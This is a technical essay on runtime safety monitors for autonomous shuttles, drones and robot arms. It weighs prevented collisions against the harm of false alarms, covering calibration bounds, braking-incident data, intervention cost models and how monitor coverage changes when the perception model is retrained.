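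The average also depends on how the scenario types are weighted. Half of the runs involve a stationary obstacle, but each type makes up a third of the average. When all 1,000 runs are weighted equally, collisions fall from 571 to 214 with RiskMonitor-T and to 179 with RiskMonitor-G. Neither weighting reflects how often these situations occur on the road.

The planner's published average collision rate in this simulator was 68.7%, but running it again without a monitor gave 63.9%. Comparing RiskMonitor with the published figure would have overstated its benefit by almost five percentage points. Because the seeds match, the study could also have counted prevented, remaining and new collisions separately, but it reports only totals. In the 250 oncoming runs, collisions fell from 213 to 139 with RiskMonitor-G. The monitor could have prevented 74 collisions and caused none, or prevented 111 and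 caused 37 new ones.

An always-brake baseline is missing too. It would be particularly useful for the oncoming scenarios, where a car that stops in the other vehicle's path can still be hit. Without it, we can't tell how many of the remaining 139 collisions were due to late alarms and how many to a fallback that doesn't suit the situation.

The test can't measure how often the fallback would brake needlessly, because every scenario is dangerous. The RiskMonitor study acknowledges this and does not claim that the system is ready for real roads. The thresholds give some indication. They were chosen to maximize TPR minus FPR on simulator data that was deliberately balanced, by repeating some scenarios more often, so that 50.4% of samples were positive. At these thresholds, RiskMonitor-G's FPR ranged from 6.1% to 19.6% of planning steps, depending on the scenes. A run in that data had about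 11 steps. If false alarms were independent, between 50% and 91% of harmless drives of this length would end in a needless standstill. False alarms tend to cluster, so the true share would be lower, but a bus service could not operate with a share close to that.

### A fallback the vehicle can still reach

In the tests so far, the fallback is always available because a car can brake at any time. For other machines, the fallback may be safe only some of the time. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that lands when its camera-based perception fails. The drone can land safely in a field but not on a busy road.

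Their controller therefore makes two plans at every step. One continues the mission, and the other leads to a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without the failed perception. For the drone, these are landed states away from the road. Both plans start with the same control command, so the drone can execute that command and still switch to the second plan at the next step. If no command allows this, the drone must not continue as planned. (MPC stands for model predictive control, which computes a new plan at every step and executes only the beginning of it.)

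In a simulation with a perfect monitor, the drone slowed before the road and crossed only once it had found a path to a safe landing on the far side. A drone that looked for a landing plan only after perception had failed came down on the road. Its monitor had raised the alarm at the right moment, so testing the monitor alone would not have revealed the failure. The shuttle has the same problem at a tram crossing. It should enter only if it can get across without relying on its detector, or stop before the tracks.

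Sinha and colleagues tested the monitor itself on a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway. A network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points. An error of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees counts as a perception failure. They trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then added rain, snow and darkness in the test. The monitor's score measures how badly a second network reconstructs the image. The fallback brakes the aircraft to a stop.

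They set the threshold using 100 calibration runs. From each run with a perception failure, they took only the score at the first bad frame. These scores are independent of one another if the runs are, which avoids the problem of correlated neighboring frames. The threshold is set so that only a small share δ of the scores lies below it. On a new run with a failure,

probability of a missed failure ≤ δ + 1 / (n + 1)

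where n is the number of calibration runs with a failure. A failure counts as missed unless the alarm comes by the first bad frame, which is much stricter than the shuttle's 1.2 seconds. The bound holds however bad the monitor score is, but a bad score leads to more false alarms. It also needs enough failures. To guarantee at most 5% misses, the team needs at least 20 calibration runs with a failure, and for 1% it needs at least 100. With fewer, the method can keep its guarantee only by always raising an alarm.

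In 900 test runs, the share of missed failures stayed within the limit at every setting. The monitor rarely stopped the aircraft in a run without a perception failure, even when the limit was as low as 5%. At a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway.

Sinha and colleagues also worked out what would have happened in the stopped runs without the fallback. The aircraft would have left the runway in more than 80% of them. The remaining stops, up to a fifth, were unnecessary, although the false-positive rate was close to zero. That rate counts only stops made when perception had not failed. The comparison with the monitor off also identifies stops where perception had failed but the failure would have done no harm.

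The system can't return to normal driving after an alarm. That is acceptable for a short taxiing run, but a shuttle would have to wait for someone to restart it after every false alarm.

### Calibrating on the vehicle's own drives

The bound on missed failures assumes that the calibration runs resemble the later ones. Weather can make them differ, and so can the controller, because it determines where the vehicle goes and what its camera records. Suppose the shuttle's team calibrates the monitor on drives by a human who keeps well away from parked cars. If the software drives closer to them, perception will fail on different images, and the monitor may give those failures lower scores.

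Sinha and colleagues prove that the bound grows by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of conditions at the first failure. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sets. If it is 0.1, a guarantee of at most 5% missed failures weakens to at most 15%. In practice, nobody can calculate the distance precisely without further assumptions.

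They solve this by recording the calibration runs with the same controller that will drive later. A supervisor that knows the true position replaces the monitor and triggers the fallback at the first perception failure. If the environment also stays the same, the distance is zero and the original bound holds. This is easy in simulation, but on a real road the team needs an independent way to measure the true position, such as a more accurate positioning system or a laser scanner that the shuttle's software does not use. If the team later changes the planner, for example to drive faster past parked cars, it has to calibrate again.

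### Fewer collisions, fewer completed trips

Tests on longer routes can reveal drawbacks of caution that short hazard scenarios miss. *AutoAgent0* tested an uncertainty monitor, among other methods, on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with ordinary and unusual situations. The monitor slows the car when the planner rates no candidate path clearly above the others. The planner successfully completed 102 of 160 routes (63.8%) alone and 74 (46.3%) with the monitor.

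Each method was run only once per route, but chance is unlikely to explain a loss of 28 routes. The overall driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and other violations, rose slightly, from 66.7 to 67.6. A team that looked only at this score would conclude that the monitor helped a little. The result also depends on the software, which carried out a slowdown only if it rated the slower path above the original plan.

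*AutoAgent0* also added the parts of its system to the same planner one at a time. The rule-based check rejects paths that look unsafe. Until the recovery maneuvers are added, the car responds to a rejection by falling back on cautious driving.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a rule-based check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| And better detection of objects | 74.0% | 0.050 |
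| And recovery maneuvers, such as driving around an obstacle | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with true object positions | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The check alone prevented nearly four out of five collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car had no alternative to the rejected paths. Better detection reduced collisions and increased route success by finding previously missed road users and removing false detections that had caused needless interventions. The recovery maneuvers got the car past obstacles but led to nearly three times as many collisions as stopping did. A more active fallback can cause harm that a stop would not, so the shuttle's team would want to know which collisions were new.

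In the last row, the checking system received the true positions but the planner still used its own perception, so the run is close to one with perfect perception. True positions raised the share of successful routes by seven percentage points but removed only about a quarter of the remaining collisions. *AutoAgent0* calls perception the main remaining bottleneck. That claim fits the route results better than the collision results, since most of the remaining collisions must have had other causes.

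### What a simulator gets wrong

Simulated images differ from real ones, and this can affect a monitor more than the detector it watches. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images may flag an image just because it is simulated. Ul Haq and colleagues found that simulated images were an adequate substitute for real ones when testing their steering networks, but they did not test monitors. The RiskMonitor study avoided the problem by training its monitors on simulator data, so its braking results come from different trained versions of the monitors than its results on real recordings. A team can check its own simulator by rebuilding a few real drives in it and comparing the monitor's scores on the real and simulated frames.

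Simulations often script other road users. In Ul Haq and colleagues' simulator, the starting settings determine the paths of other vehicles and pedestrians, so a driver behind the test vehicle would not react if it braked. Scripting can make the count of newly caused collisions too high or too low. In the last section's example, a vehicle follows closely during 10% of the shuttle's false stops, but only one false stop in 200 causes a collision. If the scripted following vehicle never brakes, the simulation shows a collision in one of every ten false stops, 20 times too many, and if the scenarios contain no following vehicle, it shows none.

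More realistic drivers reduce this error, but the result then depends on their reaction times. The team should vary these times and report how much the number of new collisions changes. It can also measure braking on a test track with a dummy pedestrian and use the measured stopping distances in the simulator, rather than assume, for example, that the car stops instantly, as in the CARLA pedestrian test.

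Scenario sets also contain far more danger than real driving. This is sensible for measuring prevented harm, since the shuttle would otherwise have to drive 100 simulated hours to meet one hazard. But it makes needless stops look rare next to prevented collisions. In the table of 400 scenarios, the monitor prevents 80 collisions and causes 54 needless stops without a collision, whereas on the road there would be 3,000 false alarms for each hazard.

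The team therefore needs a second set of simulations that represents ordinary driving, with the same monitor, threshold and fallback. Checking the last section's limit on false stops would take 1,500 simulated hours, about four times as much simulation as Ul Haq and colleagues ran. The simulations would still miss false alarms caused by things the simulator doesn't reproduce, such as a raindrop on the lens.

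## When acting on an alarm does more good than harm

The shuttle's monitor prevents some collisions and may cause others by stopping the shuttle for no reason. Passengers are safer with it only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Per hour of ordinary driving,

harm rate with the monitor = hazards not stopped in time + needed stops × harm per needed stop + false alarms × harm per needless stop

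Without a monitor, the harm rate is the rate of hazard episodes, 0.01 an hour. Suppose the alarm comes in time in 80% of episodes and needed stops do no harm. The monitor then prevents 0.008 collisions an hour and misses 0.002. It also causes 30 needless stops an hour, so it causes as many collisions as it prevents if each needless stop has a 1 in 3,750 chance (0.008/30) of causing one.

| Needless stops that cause a collision | Collisions from missed hazards, per 1,000 hours | Collisions from needless stops, per 1,000 hours | Total |
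|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 in 3,750 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 in 200 | 2 | 150 | 152 |

The monitor halves the number of collisions if one in 10,000 needless stops causes a collision, but raises it by a fifth if one in 3,000 does. At one in 200, the invented estimate from the section on rates, the shuttle would have 15 times as many collisions as it would without a monitor.

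The assumption that needed stops are harmless hardly matters, because there are only eight in 1,000 hours. Even if one in 200 led to a rear-end collision, they would add 0.04 collisions.

Severity matters much more. The table counts every collision equally, but a shuttle that hits a pedestrian usually does more harm than a car that rear-ends the shuttle. If the team counts one pedestrian collision as ten rear-end collisions, the monitor breaks even at one in 375. The availability cost measures the passengers' lost time separately.

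The break-even point also applies to only one threshold. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false alarms from 30 to 3 an hour and the share of hazards detected in time from 80% to 60%. If one needless stop in 3,000 causes a collision, total collisions fall from 12 to 5 per 1,000 hours. A monitor that does harm at one threshold can be worth having at a higher one, even though it misses twice as many hazards.

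### Measured harm from needless braking

Evidence on how much harm a needless stop does comes mainly from robotaxis and driver-assistance systems, not from perception monitors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated unexpected braking in Cruise's robotaxis (NHTSA, 2024), in Tesla cars using cruise control or Autopilot (NHTSA, 2026) and in Daimler trucks with automatic emergency braking (NHTSA, 2025).

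| Vehicles | What the investigators counted | Crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | 1 in 763 |
| Tesla cars | about 25,900 reports of sudden slowing | 0 | – |
| Daimler trucks | 347 reports of false braking | 24 | 1 in 14 |

Cruise's robotaxis are the closest comparison to the shuttle. At their rate of one crash in 763 stops, needless stops would cause the shuttle 39 collisions in 1,000 hours, about five times as many as its monitor prevents. But that rate comes from ten crashes in 7,632 events, which include all braking above a certain force, whether or not it was appropriate. If only a tenth of the events were needless and those caused all ten crashes, the rate for needless stops would be one in 76. If some of the crashes followed justified braking, needless braking would account for fewer than ten. The count also excludes gentler stops.

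NHTSA also reviewed incidents in which Cruise vehicles stopped and could not continue. None led to a crash or an injury, though NHTSA says the risk depends heavily on where the vehicle is standing and how visible it is. Much of the danger of a needless stop may therefore come from the braking itself.

The Tesla figures are less reassuring than they look because they cover milder events. The cars typically lost 10–20 mph over one to three seconds on fast roads without stopping, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the system. A shuttle that brakes to a standstill gives the driver behind much less room for error.

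For the trucks, the ratio is almost certainly too high, because people are more likely to report false braking if it ends in a crash. According to Daimler, the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by about 5 mph. Few drivers would file a complaint about that.

A study that records every activation avoids this bias. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) followed 150 trucks over 3.2 million miles and reviewed the video of all 264 automatic braking events. In nine, the radar was tracking an object in another lane or no valid object. In about 160 others, it was tracking a real object that the truck did not need to avoid.

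None of the 264 events led to a crash, but by the rule of three, about 170 needless events without a crash show only that the crash rate for such events is below about one in 60. The nine false activations were also very brief, averaging 0.1 seconds for one make of system and 0.29 seconds for the other. Their frequency is more informative, at one per 360,000 miles for the trucks compared with 1.3 false alarms per mile for the shuttle's monitor.

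Crash statistics measure the net effect directly. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes of US cars with and without such systems between 2010 and 2014. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, but other vehicles ran into them from behind 20% more often. If the two kinds of crash were equally common without the systems, the additional crashes cancelled 40% of the benefit. These figures include the effects of justified braking, so they do not isolate the harm of false alarms.

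Automatic braking doesn't always increase crashes from behind. In the same study, a low-speed system that braked without a warning reduced both kinds of crash, by 43% and 12%. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that driverless Waymo cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars in the same areas. That comparison covers all driving, so it can't show how much harm each needless stop causes, but it shows that a cautious automated vehicle need not be an unusual hazard to the traffic behind it.

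NHTSA (2025) found that hard braking by Zoox's robotaxis had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused an injury. In the Cruise investigation, all four crashes with injuries also involved vulnerable road users. A rear-end collision may therefore deserve more than a tenth of the weight of a pedestrian collision when a motorcycle is following the shuttle.

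These measurements are too rough to tell whether the shuttle's monitor does more good than harm at 30 false alarms an hour. The team can make this uncertainty matter less by reducing false alarms. At one false alarm per 100 hours, if the share of timely detections stayed the same, the monitor would prevent more collisions than it caused unless at least 80% of needless stops led to a collision.

### Restoring a saved moment and trying something else

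In a simulator, researchers can measure both the benefits and the drawbacks of an intervention. *RESCUE* does this for monitors that predict whether a robot-arm policy's whole attempt will fail, not whether its perception is wrong. The study measures the cost of finishing a task, not injuries. Its method would suit a simulated shuttle too.

The robot first makes an ordinary attempt, and the software saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps. The researchers then restore a saved state and try different responses from exactly that moment:

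- Continue: the policy carries on as if nothing had happened.
- Recover: the arm pauses, in some cases lowers and opens its gripper, and backs away before the policy resumes.
- Stop and reset: the attempt ends and a new one starts. The study calculates the cost of this response instead of simulating it.

Each of the first two responses is tried at least four times from each saved state, with small random changes to the arm's movements. A response qualifies if its estimated chance of succeeding in the remaining time is at least 50%. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so two successes in four tries are not enough. The recoverability horizon is the last saved state from which at least one response qualifies.

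This only works if a restored state behaves like the original. In all 3,000 replays with the original random seed, the arm moved exactly as it had the first time.

The study covers 1,562 attempts, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 continuations from saved states. The main tests use two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO-Plus, a collection of simulated tasks with altered conditions. Two further tests use easier tasks and a version of OpenVLA-OFT weakened by adding noise to its movements. For each response, the table shows how many failures had at least one state from which that response qualified.

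| Test | Failures | Continue | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, some noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first test, the scripted recovery more than doubled the number of failures the robot could still have avoided and moved the median horizon later, from step 44 to step 64 of 220. With π0.5, it moved the horizon earlier, from step 90 to step 70. With the weakened policy, it rescued fewer attempts than continuing without it.

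Responding earlier was not always better. The researchers examined 20 failures more closely, trying each response 32 times from every saved state. In eight of them, the scripted recovery's chance of success did not simply decline over time. A binary search for the deadline, like the one Shangguan and colleagues used for objects on a tray, could give a wrong answer in such cases.

### A break-even false-alarm rate

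Even if an attempt can still succeed, intervening may not be worth the cost. *RESCUE* measures all costs in resets. One reset costs 1, and a successful attempt of median length costs 0.1. For the stop-and-reset response, the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor still pays off is

break-even rate = p / (1 − p) × d × c × (F − a) / (1 + c × (b − S) + N)

The table gives the published inputs for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus. The monitor in this example measures the time since the arm last moved more than a centimetre between checks.

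| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of attempts that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | share of failures with an alarm | 0.879 |
| c | cost of one step (0.1 / 97) | 0.00103 |
| F | length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
| a | average time of the alarm in a failed attempt | step 133 |
| b | average time of a false alarm | step 61.9 |
| S | average length that the falsely stopped attempts would have had | 116 steps |
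| N | average cost of completing a task without ever intervening | 0.2972 |

Stopping a failing attempt at step 133 saves the remaining 87 steps, which are worth 0.0897 resets. It does not save the reset, because a failed attempt ends in one anyway. A false alarm causes a reset that was not necessary and a new attempt that may itself fail. It does save the 54 steps that the stopped attempt still needed, so the net cost is 1 − 0.056 + 0.297, or 1.241 resets. One needless stop therefore costs as much as 14 correct ones save. With these figures,

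break-even rate = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.241 = 1.01%

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had chosen its threshold to give 5% on a separate set of attempts. Acting on its alarms raised the number of resets per completed task by 0.0835, or 28%, with a 95% range of 0.029 to 0.139. For π0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45%, but the actual rate was 7.04%.

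A better monitor could not raise many more false alarms before acting on its alarms did more harm than good. If it detected every failure at the first step, the formula's limit would be 2.8–3.3% false alarms with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5. A threshold set for 5% false alarms, a common choice in research, would produce too many even for a perfect detector.

Like the shuttle's break-even calculation, the formula multiplies three quantities: how common failures are relative to normal operation, the share of failures the monitor catches, and the benefit of a correct alarm divided by the harm of a false one.

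### Good detection scores and no savings

*RESCUE* compared five monitors on up to four sets of attempts each, for a total of 15 combinations. For each combination, it checked five detection and timing measures: three versions of AUROC, Seligmann and colleagues' AUCPDT, and the share of alarms that came before the recoverability horizon. A measure counted in a monitor's favor only if the monitor's entire 95% range was better than the reference value.

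The detection and timing measures favored the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, but none of the 15 verdicts on the cost of completing a task favored them over never intervening. The study reports these counts as descriptive because the measures are related and the sets overlap. No monitor clearly lowered the cost, but this doesn't show that every monitor clearly raised it. For π0.5, a monitor that checks whether the policy's sampled actions agree nearly broke even, adding a cost of 0.0235 resets per task.

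Simple baselines put these scores in perspective:

| Stopping rule, OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus | Extra cost per completed task, in resets |
|---|---|
| Never stop early | 0 |
| Stop every unfinished attempt at step 168 | 0.004 |
| Monitor of jerky movements | 0.056 |
| Monitor of time since the arm last moved | 0.084 |
| Monitor of the policy's internal values | 0.499 |

The fixed-time rule uses no information about what the robot is doing, yet it had a lower penalty than any of the three monitors. The monitor of internal values did worst, even though it ranked failures well. Its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% on new tasks, although its target, like the first monitor's, was 5%.

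Random alarms turned out to be a weak baseline. Five of the 15 combinations did better than random alarms issued at the same rate, but a deliberately reversed monitor, which alarmed when the arm was moving normally, also did better on all four sets. The shuttle's monitor likewise has to do better than having no monitor, as well as better than random alarms.

Random alarms are more useful for judging timing. In attempts that the robot could still have saved by continuing, every real monitor alarmed after the horizon more than half the time, but the horizon often comes early. With OpenVLA-OFT, random alarms were also late in about 73% of cases.

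The AUROCs were high because every failed attempt in the study ran until the time limit at step 220, while successful attempts ended sooner. A score that only counts steps therefore reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all 18 validation sets and on three further sets of new tasks. This score is useless as a warning because it identifies a failure for certain only once the time is up. The difference in length also explains why correcting for length lowered one monitor's AUROC so sharply, as mentioned in the section on AUROC.

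A similar shortcut appears in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a study of language-model agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). A predictor of recoverability reached an AUROC of 0.945, but using only the task's benchmark as the predictor gave 0.796. The paper does not present the higher figure as proof of a usable signal.

### Does the cost model decide the result?

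The monitors might look better under different penalties from the ones the researchers chose. *RESCUE* partly tests this by varying the penalty for time. When the time for a successful attempt counted as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 resets, the first monitor added 0.087, 0.084, 0.076 and 0.055 to the penalty. This decrease is linear, so the monitor would break even only if a successful attempt counted as about 1.3 resets. That might be true of a long task that takes seconds to set up again, but of few others.

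Choosing the thresholds differently did not solve the problem either. When the researchers set each threshold to minimize cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new attempts. Only one combination appeared to save anything, 0.0058 resets per task, and the 95% range for that estimate included a loss.

Responding to alarms with the gentler scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra harm by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, in the two main tests no monitor clearly did better than never intervening. A shuttle that slows down at an alarm instead of stopping might similarly reduce the harm from each false alarm, but it would need earlier alarms.

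The failure rate also matters. On the weakened policy, which failed much more often, acting on alarms from the monitor of internal values did more good than harm in three of six evaluations. The largest net benefit was 0.043 resets per task, in a test where 34% of attempts failed. Acting on alarms can still do net harm when failures are common. In the test with the most noise, the monitor of time since the last movement caused a net harm of 0.26 resets, although its false-alarm rate of 9.7% was about the rate at which a detector that caught every failure would break even.

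*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports the same dependence for language-model agents. It runs each task with and without interventions, from the same starting point. The recovery rate is the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervening improves the overall result only if

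failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

For one agent, this threshold was a 74% failure rate. The agent failed on 85% of tasks without help, and the interventions improved its results or made no difference. An agent that usually succeeds would have lost more than it gained from the same interventions.

None of these variations changes the assumption that most affects the robot results, which is that a correct alarm saves only time. The stop-and-reset model assumes this because in all 262 failures the robot fumbled until the time limit and broke nothing. If each failure also damaged something and an alarm prevented the damage, the formula would add the damage to both what a correct alarm saves and the loss from never intervening. With OpenVLA-OFT, the first monitor would then break even at damage worth only 0.6 resets per failure, or about 1.3 if half of its alarms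 came too late to prevent the damage.

The objection is therefore right about machines whose failures do harm. The finding that these monitors aren't worth using holds for harmless timeouts, and it would not carry over to a robot that can drop a glass or to the shuttle. But the shuttle meets only one hazard for every 3,000 false alarms, whereas the robot arm failed in about one attempt in seven, so each collision the shuttle's monitor prevents has to make up for thousands of needless stops.

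## Why a monitor's result may not hold for a new perception model

The shuttle's monitor stops 80% of hazards in time, but that figure comes from tests with one version of the detector. Teams retrain their detectors often, and few can afford to repeat every test after each update. The formula from the section on rates seems to offer a shortcut:

rate of missed hazards = rate of hazard episodes × share missed

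A team could take a shortcut by measuring only once what share of hazard episodes the monitor misses, then measuring just the new rate of episodes after each update to the perception model. If an update halves that rate from 0.010 to 0.005 an hour, and the monitor missed 20% of episodes before the update, the shortcut predicts 0.001 missed episodes an hour. The actual rate depends on which episodes the update removed, because the monitor may miss a different share of those that remain.

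| | Hazards per hour | Stopped | Missed | Timely detection share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 80% |
| Shortcut's prediction | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 80% |
| Update removes only hazards the monitor stopped | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 60% |
| Update removes the missed hazards first | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 100% |
| Update removes stopped hazards and adds some missed ones | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 40% |

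If the update removes only hazards that the monitor already stopped, the harm rate stays at 0.002 an hour. This could easily happen. When the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view on a clear day, the monitor probably catches the error, and a better detector probably wouldn't make it. A pedestrian in dark clothes on a rainy night may still be difficult for both.

### A safer controller and a less safe car

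*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect in the CARLA simulator. The controller is a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands and learns by trial and error. The monitor contains no machine learning. It uses a laser scanner, which the controller does not use, and compares two successive scans to estimate how fast the car is approaching an object. The monitor brakes if the gap is shorter than the braking distance. It therefore checks the controller's actions rather than a perception output.

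They saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and left the monitor unchanged. Each version drove 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. A trip ended at the destination or at the first crash. They then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the crash by chance.

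Terrosi and colleagues mainly measure the timely detection share, which they call "coverage", as does much of the literature on checked systems. This measure is unrelated to the coverage in a risk-coverage curve.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km, monitor off | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Share prevented | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
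| Crashes per km, monitor on | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km, monitor off | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Share prevented | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| Crashes per km, monitor on | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the controller. But with twice as many vehicles, C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 when the monitor was off and 18% more when it was on. From C2 to C5, crashes the monitor could prevent fell from 0.52 to 0.31 per km, while those it could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20.

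Using the share measured with C2, the shortcut would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km for C5, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low. The shortcut did work for C1 and C2 in normal traffic, where the share was the same for both and the crash rate with the monitor on fell by almost half, as predicted.

Chance could explain part of the increase from C2 to C5. Each version drove 600 trips at each traffic level, with at most one crash per trip. Even if all the trips were independent, the measured 18% increase would be compatible with a true change anywhere from a 4% decrease to a 45% increase. The rise in the rate at all four traffic levels is more convincing evidence of a real increase. The drop in the share prevented, from 75% to 60%, is too large to be explained by which trips were chosen, but another training run might have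 produced a different pattern.

At the two traffic levels with extra vehicles, the share of time steps with a false alarm also rose between C1 and C5, from 0.4% to 0.8%, although the monitor was the same.

Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real cars. Even their best controller crashed about once every 3.4 km in normal traffic. They offer the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. The simulation also left out crashes caused by false alarms. For example, a controller might learn a bold maneuver that it would complete safely if the monitor didn't respond by braking hard in front of another car. They conclude that a team has to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part, which takes much more work than assessing them separately.

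### Why the share depends on both parts

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, had already explained the effect for conventional software. They describe a main program and a checker that sees only the program's inputs and outputs. In their example, the program calculates sines and the checker flags any result above 1, which no sine can exceed. If the program's only bug produces results of 1.2, the checker catches every failure. If a programmer fixes that bug but introduces one that gives 0.5 instead of 0.8, the checker catches none of the resulting failures.

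They also show what goes wrong when a team multiplies averages. In the shuttle's terms,

missed hazards = average hazard rate × (1 − average share stopped) − covariance

The covariance is positive if the monitor does best in the situations where the detector creates the most hazards, and negative if it does worst there. Suppose the shuttle drives half its hours by day and half at night:

| | Hazards per 100 hours | Share stopped | Missed per 100 hours |
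|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.2 | 95% | 0.01 |
| Night | 1.8 | 65% | 0.63 |
| Average | 1.0 | 80% | 0.32 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.20 missed hazards per 100 hours, but the true figure is 0.32 because the covariance is −0.12. The team can avoid this error by weighting each share by hazards instead of hours, which gives 68%. But the 68% holds only while nine in ten hazards happen at night, and an update to the detector can change that proportion.

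According to Popov and Strigini, an improvement is certain in advance to help only if it fixes some failures without causing new ones. Retraining a neural network may cause new ones. A team can look for them by running the old and new detectors on the same recordings and listing the frames that only the new one gets wrong. Finding none would be encouraging, but the recordings cover only a small part of what the shuttle may encounter.

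An old measurement can sometimes carry over. Popov and Strigini give the example of a computer whose memory errors come from cosmic rays. Engineers can expose it to stronger radiation of the same kind, which makes errors more frequent without changing their mix. A checker should then catch the same share of them, unless they arrive faster than the computer can recover. With artificial software bugs, however, the share a checker catches may be unrelated to the share of the program's real bugs that it catches.

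The same problem arises if the shuttle's team tests its monitor by deleting pedestrians from the detector's output. A laser scanner would catch many of these artificial misses. A monitor based on the network's uncertainty might catch almost none, because the network detected the pedestrians with high confidence. Neither result shows how well the monitor catches the detector's own misses.

### A second channel that might be perfect

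Multiplying two channels' failure rates is valid in one special case. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied systems that either of two channels can bring to a safe state. If each channel fails on one in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act, both will usually fail on more than one in a million, because occasions that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other.

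Their solution is to make the second channel so simple that it might contain no faults at all. One of them had worked on assessing the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, where a program of about 100,000 lines had a much simpler hard-wired backup. For such a backup, an assessor can estimate the probability that it has any fault, instead of how often it fails. Then

probability that both fail ≤ probability that the main channel fails × probability that the second is imperfect

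The bound on the chance that both channels fail together is the main channel's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the backup is imperfect. It assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. Whether the backup has a fault does not depend on the occasion, so the bound holds even if some occasions are hard for both channels. If the main channel fails one time in 1,000 and the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in a million. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for mistakes common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, and suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value, which is ten times the bound in this example.

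This reasoning would also make updates easier. Retraining the main channel doesn't introduce a fault into the second, so the team would only have to measure the main channel's new failure rate and check that the two channels share no new weakness.

For a monitor that watches a continuously running system, Littlewood and Rushby also include the harm from needless activation:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + N × P₂)

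| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c₁, c₂ | harm from a missed failure and from a needless activation |
| F | failures of the main channel per hour |
| N | needless activations per hour if the monitor is imperfect in this respect |
| P₁, P₂ | probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching failures and at avoiding needless activations |
| M₁, M₂ | missed failures and needless activations per hour that come from shared parts |

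A monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect at catching failures already reduces the risk considerably. The chance that it is imperfect at avoiding needless activations may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless those activations do little harm or tests show that they would be rare.

The shuttle's monitor is known to miss hazards and raise false alarms, so P₁ and P₂ are both 1 in this bound. Ignoring shared parts, the bound is then the harm from all 0.01 hazards an hour plus the harm from 30 needless stops. The 80% of hazards that the monitor stops don't lower the bound, because the bound is calculated as if any imperfect monitor were useless.

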